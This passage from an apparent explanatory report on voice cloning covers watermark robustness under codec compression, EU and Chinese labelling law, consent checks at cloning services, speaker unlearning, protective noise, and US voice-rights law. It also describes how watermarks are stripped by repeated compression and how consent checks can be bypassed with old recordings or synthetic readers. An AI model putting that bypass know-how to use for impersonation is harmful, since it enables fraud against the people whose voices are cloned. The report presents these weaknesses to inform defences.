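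Lee and colleagues kept one threshold throughout, set so that at most 1% of unmarked synthetic clips exceeded it. They then applied the same detector to marked speech from the dialogue system Moshi and to 1,000 human recordings:

| Processing | AudioSeal found | Humans flagged by AudioSeal | Redwing found | Humans flagged by Redwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.3% | 95% | 0.5% |
| MP3, eight times | 100% | 4.4% | 93.5% | 0.7% |
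| Opus, eight times | 76.3% | 7.0% | 90.7% | 0.6% |
| Mimi, eight times | 22.5% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 0.7% |
| EnCodec, eight times | 82.3% | 79.1% | 85.0% | 0.5% |

After eight passes of EnCodec compression, AudioSeal's detector flagged human speech almost as often as marked speech, so its 82.3% detection rate does not show that it could tell them apart. Most recordings go through fewer than eight passes, but a single pass through Mimi cut AudioSeal's detection rate to 0.2%. Redwing is the researchers' own method, and they fitted it to Mimi. WavMark, Timbre and a newer watermark, CRAW, flagged at most 1.6% of the human recordings in the same tests, so not all watermarks have high false-alarm rates.

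Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, made their watermark more robust by training it on neural codecs. It held up better than AudioSeal against several of them, but not against Mimi. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect it after four passes through that codec. Training on one codec protects only partly against others. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training with either Mimi or the SNAC codec helped against several codecs not used in training, but training with Mimi did not protect against SNAC, or the reverse. People who try to remove a watermark can often succeed, so watermarks are most useful on speech that nobody has tried to disguise.

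### Telephone calls

An ordinary phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, half as many as AudioSeal uses, and cuts off most sound above about 3,400 hertz. Lee and colleagues separately tested two effects of a phone line, a filter at 3,500 hertz and coarse rounding of samples. Neither noticeably reduced detection of AudioSeal or Redwing. A real call combines both with background noise and lost data, so these results are only mildly encouraging.

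*CallShield* (2026) calls existing watermarks poorly suited to live calls, partly because AudioSeal works on one-second clips, and presents a system that marks 40-millisecond pieces instead. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes another system, meant to protect smartphone users from voice scams. Its watermark withstood common call distortions and the better phone codecs, but heavy compression weakened it substantially, and strong filtering reduced its AUC to 0.76 in one test and 0.54 in another (guessing gives 0.5). A watermark that a bank can detect in a file may therefore be undetectable in a call.

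### Speech without a watermark

A watermark can identify generated speech only if the generator adds one and the listener has the right detector. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector on six watermarking methods and tested it on three others. Its AUC was about 0.63, and in one test it found only 9% of the marked clips. A newsroom may therefore need a separate detector for each service. If it ran ten, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, nearly one in ten genuine recordings would set off at least one.

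Users of an open-weight model can skip the step that adds a watermark. Developers can make this harder by training the model on watermarked speech, so that the model itself produces the watermark. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that such a watermark has the same weaknesses as the one in the training data.

For this reason, the absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a voice is genuine. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 requests to a bank use a cloned voice. Suppose a fifth of the clones come from services that mark their speech, and the bank's watermark detector finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It catches 95 clones and flags 95 genuine customers. About 4.1% of the calls that pass are still clones, only slightly below the original 5%.

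Marking speech from the large services is still worthwhile. Most people who generate speech have no reason to hide it and use whatever service is convenient. Some abusers also use these services. The fake Biden call of January 2024 was made with ElevenLabs, and San Roman and colleagues cite it as a case where a watermark could have allowed quick action. If the watermark contained a readable identifier, investigators could also use the company's records to trace a clip to an account. But giving each customer an identifier is also risky. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to monitor dissidents, and companies could use them to find whistleblowers.

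Lee and colleagues write that a detection alone should not count as proof of origin, and a school shouldn't accuse a student of faking a recording without other evidence.

### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market on that date had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) summarises two further duties: users must know when they are interacting with an AI system, and deepfakes must carry a clear label. A speech deepfake is broadly audio that resembles a real person and that listeners could mistake for authentic speech.

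The article doesn't prescribe AudioSeal, C2PA or any other technique. On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code with practical steps. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the marking and labelling duties, which helps because national authorities may interpret the article differently. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

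The rules also affect people outside Europe. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the code and applied its marking everywhere. This shows that a large provider may prefer one system for all its customers, though it isn't evidence about voice services.

### China's rules

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the rules cover online services that create or distribute AI-generated content and require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is one that people can notice, such as an audio cue in speech. The law firm CMS notes that labels must appear at specified positions. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) adds that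 platforms must verify and preserve the labels.

Cloned voices were part of the debate behind these rules. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos, viewed more than 120 million times, in which an imitation of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic and insulted people. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels and giving others the tools to do so, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains. The rules can be enforced against services and platforms, but this does not make it easier to detect a label that someone has removed.

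### What a quiz agent would have to do

For a quiz agent that speaks to the public, the main duties come to roughly this:

| Situation | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | Machine-readable mark, and a notice that the learner is talking to an AI | Noticeable label, and metadata in audio files |
| Clone of a real teacher | The same, plus a deepfake label if learners could take it for the teacher | The same labels as for a stock voice |
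| Audio that learners can download | The mark has to be in the file | Both kinds of label have to be in the file |

In Europe, the company that supplies the voice would normally add the mark, but a developer who sells the finished agent should check that it is there. The agent can give the other notices in its first sentences: "I'm an AI quiz partner. My voice is a computer copy of Ms Martin's, and she hasn't checked my answers." The last clause isn't legally required, but it addresses the risk that learners will attribute the agent's mistakes to their teacher. A notice should also appear on screen for learners who join late or can't hear the spoken one. In China, the developer could use a short spoken label at the start and add the metadata whenever a learner saves a recording.

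Quiz audio is difficult to watermark because many replies are very short. "Correct" lasts about half a second, which is shorter than the one-second clips used to train AudioSeal, and the app may compress the sound before it reaches the learner. A developer should run the watermark detector on audio saved from a learner's device, including the shortest replies, as well as on the TTS system's output files.

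## Consent checks and the right to one's voice

Microsoft's researchers tested VALL-E on the assumption that the target speaker had agreed. In the ethics statement on their sample page, they recommend that any version that clones strangers' voices in the real world include a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthesized speech.

In the VALL-E experiments, the speakers' consent was only assumed. The LibriSpeech readers whose voices VALL-E copied were volunteers who had placed their audiobooks in the public domain years before anyone could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Legally they had allowed almost any use, but they can hardly have had voice cloning in mind.

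The statement doesn't specify who should check the approval, how to verify that the person approving is the one on the recording, what the approval covers, or whether the speaker can withdraw it. It also doesn't specify who should run the detector or how accurate it must be. A fraudster can choose a generator that a given detector wasn't trained on, so much depends on the consent checks made before cloning.

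### What a consent check can establish

Suppose a user wants to clone a colleague's voice from a podcast without asking. The simplest check is a box the user ticks to confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. This lets the company hold the user responsible later, but it doesn't stop a user who is willing to lie.

A service can instead require a recording in which the speaker consents. The podcast is no longer enough, but the user could read the consent statement aloud or reuse one the colleague recorded for something else. If the service shows a new phrase each time and gives the user a few seconds to record it, an old recording won't contain the right words. The user can still read the phrase, so the service also needs speaker verification to check that the phrase and the voice prompt come from the same person.

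| Check | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box to tick | Honest mistakes about permission | The user lies |
| Recorded statement | Cloning from public audio alone | Someone else reads it, or the recording is old |
| Fresh phrase | Reuse of an old recording | Someone else reads it |
| Voice match | A different person reading | A synthetic voice reads the phrase |

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration that combines several of these ideas. A language model writes a new consent sentence that names the cloning model, plus a second sentence with varied sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and cloning starts only if a speech recogniser finds the expected words. The system then uses this recording as the voice prompt, so it does not need to check separately that the consenting speaker's voice matches the one being cloned.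 That check is still necessary for clones made from older recordings.

Hugging Face acknowledges that another TTS system could speak the consent sentence. This is a serious gap, because speaker verification rarely rejects good clones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them from people trying to clone someone else's voice. If the impostors read the phrase in their own voices, a verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of honest users and wrongly accepts 2% of impostors would turn away 198 of the 9,900 honest users and let through two of the 100 impostors. If the impostors all used clones and the verifier performed like the best ones that Tang and Groh tested, about 95 would pass.

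A detector for synthetic speech could catch some of those 95, and this is one of the better places to use one. The service controls how the recording reaches it, so the audio doesn't have to pass through a phone line. A false alarm also does little harm, since an honest user can try again or ask a staff member to check.

None of these steps establishes who the speaker is. Two matching recordings show at most that the same person made both, whatever name the user typed in. They also can't show that the person understood the request or felt free to refuse it. Having the speaker read a sentence that states the purpose helps with understanding, since it is harder to trick someone into reading "I agree to the cloning of my voice" than a line about the weather.

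### The checks at Microsoft and ElevenLabs

Microsoft now sells voice cloning, which it had previously only demonstrated. Its *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) describes a TTS model that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Customers must apply for access to this feature and supply a recorded consent statement and a voice prompt for each voice.

In Microsoft's English version of the consent statement, speakers give their first and last names and state that they know a named company will use recordings of their voice to create and use a synthetic version. Customers can record the statement in Microsoft's web portal or upload a file. The wording is the same each time, so the check can't distinguish a new recording from an old one. Naming the company partly makes up for this, because a statement recorded for one company can't be used for another.

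According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech*, the company may then transcribe the statement and compare it with the required script, and may compare the speaker's voiceprint with the voice prompt to confirm a match "with reasonable confidence". Microsoft doesn't promise that every recording goes through both checks, and the document doesn't give the threshold or the error rate.

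Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms for custom voices require the speaker's explicit written permission and limit each voice to uses Microsoft approved at registration. Its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* has also ruled out imitating politicians, even with their consent. A voice match couldn't enforce that rule, because a consenting politician would pass it.

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of voice cloning, and its rules are stricter for professional clones, for which it retrains its model on at least half an hour of speech. According to ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, the user has ten seconds to read a text from the screen, and the company compares that recording with the uploaded speech. After five failures, the user has to ask staff to verify the voice manually.

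Repeated attempts weaken any check a little. If an impostor had a 1% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In practice, the same two voices give similar scores every time, so the increase is probably smaller. But honest users need the extra attempts. ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* advises them to use the same equipment and tone as in their samples, which suggests that changing microphones can make them fail.

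Under the same guide, nobody may make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with that person's consent. The owner of the voice has to create the clone in their own account and can then share it through a private link.

The checks on instant clones, which need only a minute or two of audio, are less clear. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* says that both kinds of clone include a spoken verification step, but another ElevenLabs guide describes only a consent box to tick for instant cloning. *Voice cloning* also says that verification can't guarantee that the voice belongs to the requester, only that the requester was present and took part. The voice comparison for professional clones ought to show more than that.

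ElevenLabs has other controls that don't depend on the speaker's cooperation. It blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk voices", according to the safety policy quoted by ConductAtlas, and it says it can trace any audio it generates to the user responsible. Tracing helps investigators after harm has occurred, if the user gave real details.

### Consumer Reports' test of six services

Companies describe in their own documents how a consent check should work. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried out the services of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

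The testers used existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that these four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Descript made the testers record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports found that users could easily get around this. Resemble AI had somewhat better protection than the four, but it was also imperfect.

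The test shows what an ordinary customer could do, but not how many customers misuse these services, and its results are now 21 months old. ElevenLabs says that instant cloning includes verification. If that is true for every account, it would fix the fault Consumer Reports found in the company's service, but only a repeat of the test could confirm this.

Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent, and wants authorities to enforce existing consumer-protection law against services with minimal safeguards. These measures would not affect someone who runs an open-weight model at home, but they could deter casual misuse of the commercial services.

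### Teaching a model to refuse a voice

Consent checks protect people when someone tries to clone their voice. Speaker unlearning aims to protect them by training the model to fail at copying particular voices. This training is needed because a zero-shot system can copy even people who were left out of its training data.

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Voicebox not to imitate people who wanted to opt out. They kept a copy of the original model as a teacher and had it read texts without a voice prompt, which produces speech in a random voice. They then gave the model they were training the same texts with a prompt from a person who wanted to opt out, and trained it to produce the teacher's random voice. With prompts from everyone else, it continued to learn ordinary cloning. As a result, the model still speaks clearly when it receives a forbidden prompt,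 but in a different voice.

After the model was made to forget certain speakers, the similarity score for those speakers was more than 75% lower, while the score for other speakers fell by about 3%.

Unlearning has practical limits. People who want protection must give recordings of their voices to the developer whose model they don't want imitating them, and the developer must train the model again as new requests arrive. Unlearning in one model has no effect on any other. Users of an open-weight model can keep an older copy or train the new one further.

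There is also a problem of scale, which is easiest to see with the kind of blocklist that ElevenLabs keeps for celebrities. Suppose the software compares each new voice with every voice on the list, and an innocent user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one of them by accident. With 100 names on the list, about 1% of innocent users match someone. With 10,000 names the share is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

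if the matches are independent. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but let more real imitations through. Blocking suits a short list of people whom fraudsters often imitate, such as heads of government. It can't protect a whole population, most of whom have voices that resemble somebody else's.

### Adding noise before publishing a recording

People can also alter their recordings before they publish them. The aim is to add a quiet signal *δ* to the speech *s* so that a cloning system computes the wrong speaker embedding. If *g* is the encoder that turns a recording into an embedding, software searches for a *δ* that makes

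similarity(*g*(*s* + *δ*), *g*(*s*))

as low as possible while keeping *δ* hard to hear. A watermark changes the audio in a similar way, but its purpose is to help a detector, whereas protective noise is there to mislead a cloning system.

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, tested this approach against five speech synthesizers and report a protection rate of more than 95%, even for systems whose inner workings their software couldn't use. Those synthesizers are from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of protection against the systems of 2026.

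*De-AntiFake* (2025) reports that audio clean-up methods can remove much of the noise added to protect recordings from cloning, although the remaining distortion still makes the clones somewhat worse. Low-bit-rate codecs may also remove this noise, as they do watermarks.

The protective noise in a recording is also fixed once the recording is published, while an attacker can wait for a better cloning system or better noise-removal software. The method doesn't protect speech that is already online or that a stranger records on the phone. It may still be worthwhile for someone who publishes a lot of new speech, but it isn't reliable enough to justify posting a recording that one would otherwise keep private.

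### Whose voice is it in law?

Copying a recording of someone's voice can infringe copyright, but copyright doesn't normally protect the sound of the voice against imitation.

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case, shows the difference. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to clients who, they allege, promised to use them only for purposes such as academic research. They later found that Lovo, one of the four services with a tick-box in Consumer Reports' test, was selling synthetic versions of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but allowed claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice to continue.

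The ruling decided only which claims could go forward, not whether Lovo did what the actors allege. Still, it suggests that a person's best protection against a voice clone may come from state law and the exact terms under which they provided a recording.

Tennessee has gone further than most states in protecting people's voices. Its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, gives everyone a right to their image and voice, including simulations of the voice. People can sue anyone who publishes such a simulation without permission or offers a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes that the act also protects record labels that have contracts with artists.

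The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would create a similar right for the whole United States. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main supporters, tried to get it through the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

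The bill would let people take action against those who distribute unauthorised replicas of their voice or appearance, and against products or services primarily designed to make such replicas. Online platforms would have to take replicas down after a complaint. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work.

Both the bill and the Tennessee act apply to a tool based on its main purpose, so a general cloning service with many honest customers would probably fall outside both even if it never checked anyone's consent. The rules would mostly affect software made for impersonation, leaving the fault that Consumer Reports found to consumer-protection law.

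In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against realistic digital imitations to the country's copyright act. The proposal would let people stop others from publishing such imitations of their appearance or voice without consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last until 50 years after death. Because the proposal concerns material made available to the public, fraud law would probably still cover a cloned voice in a private phone call.

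After the fake Biden call of January 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, a piece of investor research, points out that the ruling gives regulators and state attorneys general a direct way to enforce the law. The act protects the person being called, not the voice's owner, because it generally requires only the recipient's consent to a call that uses an artificial voice. A company whose customers have agreed to automated calls wouldn't break this rule by using a stolen voice, though it could break others.

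### The free-speech objections

A right to one's voice limits what other people can say with it. Satirists have long imitated politicians, and a documentary may recreate a speech that nobody recorded. When the Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act, several of its members, including Mike Lee and Alex Padilla, asked for further changes. Lee worried that the bill could discourage lawful speech.

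NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects mainly to the incentives. Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a satirical clip and thinks there is a 2% chance that the clip is unlawful. If leaving it up risked the full penalty, the expected cost would be 0.02 × $750,000 = $15,000, and few clips earn close to that. Deleting the clip costs the platform almost nothing, so it has good reason to delete any clip that draws a complaint.

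The bill's sponsors can partly answer this, because the calculation overstates the usual risk. The maximum penalty is $750,000, and it applies only to platforms that make no good-faith effort. The bill also exempts parody, news reporting and documentaries, among other uses. Senator Chris Coons, who introduced it, calls it a "real compromise". YouTube and TikTok, which would have to carry out the removals, support it.

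People whose clips are removed could also object. The platform would forward the objection to the person who complained and restore the clip unless that person sued within 14 days (Holland & Knight, 2026). That wait is acceptable for a song or an advertisement but long for a joke about an election. Anyone who knowingly filed a false objection would owe at least $25,000. Honest users would not owe this penalty if courts applied it as written, but someone unsure whether a clip counts as parody may still decide not to object.

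Much of the disagreement arises because the bill protects two different interests. Listeners don't want to be misled, and a clear label largely addresses that concern. The owner of a voice may lose work to a clone or simply not want to be cloned. A label doesn't help a voice actor who loses an audiobook job to their own clone, even if the clone is honestly marked as AI.

A law against deception could therefore be much narrower than NO FAKES and would threaten less speech, but it wouldn't have helped Lehrman and Sage much with their lost work. The case for the broader right is strongest for commercial uses, where the clone replaces a person who would have charged for the job, and weakest for political speech, where removing lawful material does the most harm. The bill's exemptions roughly reflect this difference, but its removal procedure doesn't, because a platform has to decide quickly and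 suffers little of the harm when it wrongly removes a clip.

### A teacher lends a voice to a quiz agent

Ms Martin teaches chemistry, and her school would like its quiz agent to speak in her voice. A consent check at the cloning service would confirm that she took part. It wouldn't settle what the school may do with the clone next year, so she and the school need a written agreement. It might look like this:

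| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Quiz questions for her two chemistry courses, in the school's own app |
| Duration | One school year, or until she leaves the school if that is sooner |
| Withdrawal | At any time and without a reason; the school changes to a stock voice within a week |
| Storage | One voice prompt, which the school deletes once it has generated the questions |
| Permitted speech | Only text that she has approved |

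The scope of consent should be narrow, because a general permission to use "recordings for educational purposes" could cover a product that the school sells to others. The NO FAKES bill is a useful model, though it isn't law. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* explains that a licence would have to be in writing, specify the intended uses, and last no more than ten years during the person's lifetime. Ten years is far too long for this purpose, because courses change and Ms Martin may feel differently after hearing what students do with her voice. A one-year term would require the school to ask her again after a year.

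The choice of supplier affects how much control she has. With an ElevenLabs professional clone, she would have to create the voice herself in her own account and share it with the school, and nobody could export it as a file. With Microsoft, the school would be the customer. It would upload her consent statement, in which she names the school, and would manage the voice.

The school can delete the voice prompt from Microsoft's service, but Microsoft reserves the right to keep a copy of the voice model for as long as necessary to protect its services. It also keeps the consent recording. The school therefore can't promise to erase everything, and the agreement should list what Microsoft retains.

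Backups need attention too, because voice prompts are small files that are easy to copy and overlook. Stored as VALL-E's audio tokens, a three-second prompt takes up 1,800 tokens × 10 bits = 18,000 bits, or 2,250 bytes, about as much as a page of plain text.

Withdrawal should cost the school so little that nobody is tempted to talk her out of it. If the school keeps the text of every question, it can easily regenerate the recordings in a stock voice. Two hundred questions of 100 characters each come to 20,000 characters, which would cost 44 cents at the $22 per million characters that Microsoft charges for MAI-Voice-1. The school cannot recall recordings that students have already downloaded, which is a good reason not to offer downloads.

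The limit on what the agent may say is the hardest term to enforce. An instruction such as "never discuss grades in Ms Martin's voice" works only if a language model follows it in every conversation. It is safer to generate the approved questions once, store the audio and then remove the agent's access to the clone. The agent then cannot say anything else in her voice, whatever a student types. It uses a stock voice for feedback, marks and answers to unexpected questions. The opening notice that the agent is an AI and the other labelling duties still apply.

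Under this arrangement, Ms Martin's clone can't respond to a student's mistake, so the cloned voice loses some of its appeal. The loss is probably small, because there is no good evidence that a familiar voice helps students learn.

Her consent also has to be freely given. A teacher may find it hard to refuse an employer, especially if colleagues have already agreed. The school should offer the stock voice as an equally good option and keep her decision out of any assessment of her work. In the European Union, people who have consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

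### What the person called can do

A stranger who finds Ms Martin's voice in a video of a school concert isn't bound by any agreement. If the stranger phones her father in her voice and asks for money, her father has to find out whether the call is genuine, and he can't rely on how the caller sounds.

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people, recommends in Arshad's report that families agree on a secret code word. When a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money, the person called asks for the word. The word should not be discoverable on social media, and the family should replace it once anyone has said it to a suspicious caller. This check can fail if a frightened relative forgets the word or a supposed kidnapper refuses to let the victim speak again.

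Calling back requires no preparation. The father hangs up and rings his daughter on the number he already has. He shouldn't use a number the caller gives him or trust the caller ID, which callers can fake. If she doesn't answer, he can try her workplace or someone likely to be with her. A call like this finally exposed the fake kidnapping in California. Someone too afraid to hang up can ask another person to call, or send a message from a second device.

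Both methods work no matter how good the clone is, and they also expose a human impostor. If the request was genuine, calling back takes the father only a minute, and his daughter knows why he called.

Companies can apply the same rule to payments. An employee who receives an urgent request from a manager by phone or video confirms it by calling a number in the company directory before sending money. The rule should cover every request above a certain amount, including genuine ones from the chief executive, so that no employee has to decide whether a superior sounds suspicious.
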